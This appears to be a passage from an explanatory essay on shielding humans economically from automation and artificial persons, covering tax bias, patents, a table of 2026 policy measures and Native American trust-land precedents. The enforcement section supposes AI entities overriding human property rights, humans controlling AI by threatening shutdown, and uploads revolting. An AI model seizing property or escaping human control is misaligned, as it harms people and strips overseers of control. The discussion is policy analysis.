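It is hard to tell in advance which inventions will help workers. A coding agent that helps a developer work faster this year could do the whole job next year. Changing the tax system may be easier than choosing between inventions. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software. This difference encourages a company to buy a machine even when a person would do the work slightly more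 cheaply before tax. Equal rates would remove that bias, but would not save a job that a machine could do for a fifteenth of the cost.

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that governments already play a large role in services such as education and healthcare, which gives them many ways to support workers. A city could keep human teachers even if software taught equally well. If a teacher cost $60,000 a year and the software $5,000, taxpayers would in effect pay $55,000 for the job. That might be worthwhile if people valued the work itself, but otherwise the city could give the teacher the money and let her stay at home. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that retired people show that many humans can live well without a job.

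Steering might also keep enhancement from benefiting only the rich. Shorter patents would help by letting free versions appear sooner. If an enhancement improves by 20% a year, the best version would be about 38 times as good as a free version that lags it by twenty years, but only about 6 times as good as one that lags by ten. Shorter patents also reduce the reward for inventing the enhancement, however, so progress might slow.

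HIV drugs are an encouraging precedent. Treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per patient until 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. About 30 million people now receive treatment, many of them in poor countries. But rich countries had effective treatment from 1996, and millions elsewhere died before they could get it. Even a ten-year delay could badly harm unenhanced humans if the enhanced could use their head start to buy land.

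Sharing enhancement would do little to protect people from artificial minds, which would still need far less than any altered human.

### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments had adopted few measures intended to protect humans from low-need persons. The table lists the closest measures in force.

| Protection | Closest measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Land people may not sell | About 56 million acres of Native American trust land | Covers one group's land only |
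| Limits on artificial owners | American state laws that deny AI personhood | A company run by AI can still buy land |
| Tax on rent | Norway's 78% tax on oil profits, Estonia's tax on land without buildings | Neither pays residents a dividend |
| Income for everyone | Alaska's dividend | Far too small to live on |
| Tax on machine labour | South Korea's 2017 cut in tax breaks for automation | Reduced a subsidy but did not tax machines |
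| Ban on copying | Bans on human cloning in dozens of countries | Do not cover software |

Norway's oil tax supports Korinek and Stiglitz's argument about rent, because companies have kept drilling despite the tax. They can deduct their costs, so the tax falls mainly on profits they make because the oil is there.

Proposals to tax automation have made little progress. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017, and US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in 2025. Meanwhile, Delaware and Argentina were considering laws that would make it easier for AI to run companies.

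### Who would enforce the protections?

Someone would have to enforce all these measures, perhaps against artificial persons who are richer and more capable than the humans being protected. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that their proposals assume AI entities will not use their powers to override humans' property rights. They think humans could control AI of roughly human intelligence, for instance by threatening to switch off its computers. If the gap in intelligence grew too large, humans would be no more able to enforce their property rights than a two-year-old would be against adults.

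Even a two-year-old who inherits a house can keep it, because a trustee looks after it and a court will punish a trustee who steals it. Most adults support this arrangement, partly because the same courts protect their own houses. Hanson made a similar argument about uploads. He pointed out that short people could in theory band together to kill everyone tall, but they have tall friends, and they might be the next victims once such killing began. He thought uploads would be least likely to revolt if they lived, worked and traded with everyone else.

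Laws that protect everyone's property may be easier to enforce than special protections for humans, because artificial persons would also benefit from them. An artificial person who owned land would want courts to punish theft, but would gain from the repeal of a tax that funded human incomes or a ban on buying land from humans. However, ordinary property rights also allow humans to sell what they own, so these rights may not be enough to protect them.

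American courts have sometimes protected Native Americans' ordinary property better than their special rights. In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress opened the reservation to settlers without that consent, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

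The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Choate v. Trapp* (1912). The federal government had promised members of the Choctaw and Chickasaw tribes a temporary tax exemption on their plots, but Oklahoma tried to tax the land before the exemption expired. The court ruled that the exemption was private property and had the same constitutional protection as other people's property.

Some broken promises led to compensation much later. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. Individual landowners also sued the government for mismanaging the income from their trust land. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the settlement led to a programme that bought shares in divided plots from 2012 to 2022 and returned them to tribes.

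The United States has largely kept its promise to hold tribal land in trust since 1934, and more land is in trust now than was then. Congress withdrew recognition from more than 100 tribes in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of them lost their land as a result, but it later restored recognition to some.

Native Americans could not have forced the government to keep that promise. Congress changed its policy partly because a 1928 report commissioned by the government described the harm of allotment, and enough powerful people cared. Humans could expect similar treatment from much stronger artificial persons only if those persons cared about human welfare or had their own reasons to keep a similar promise.
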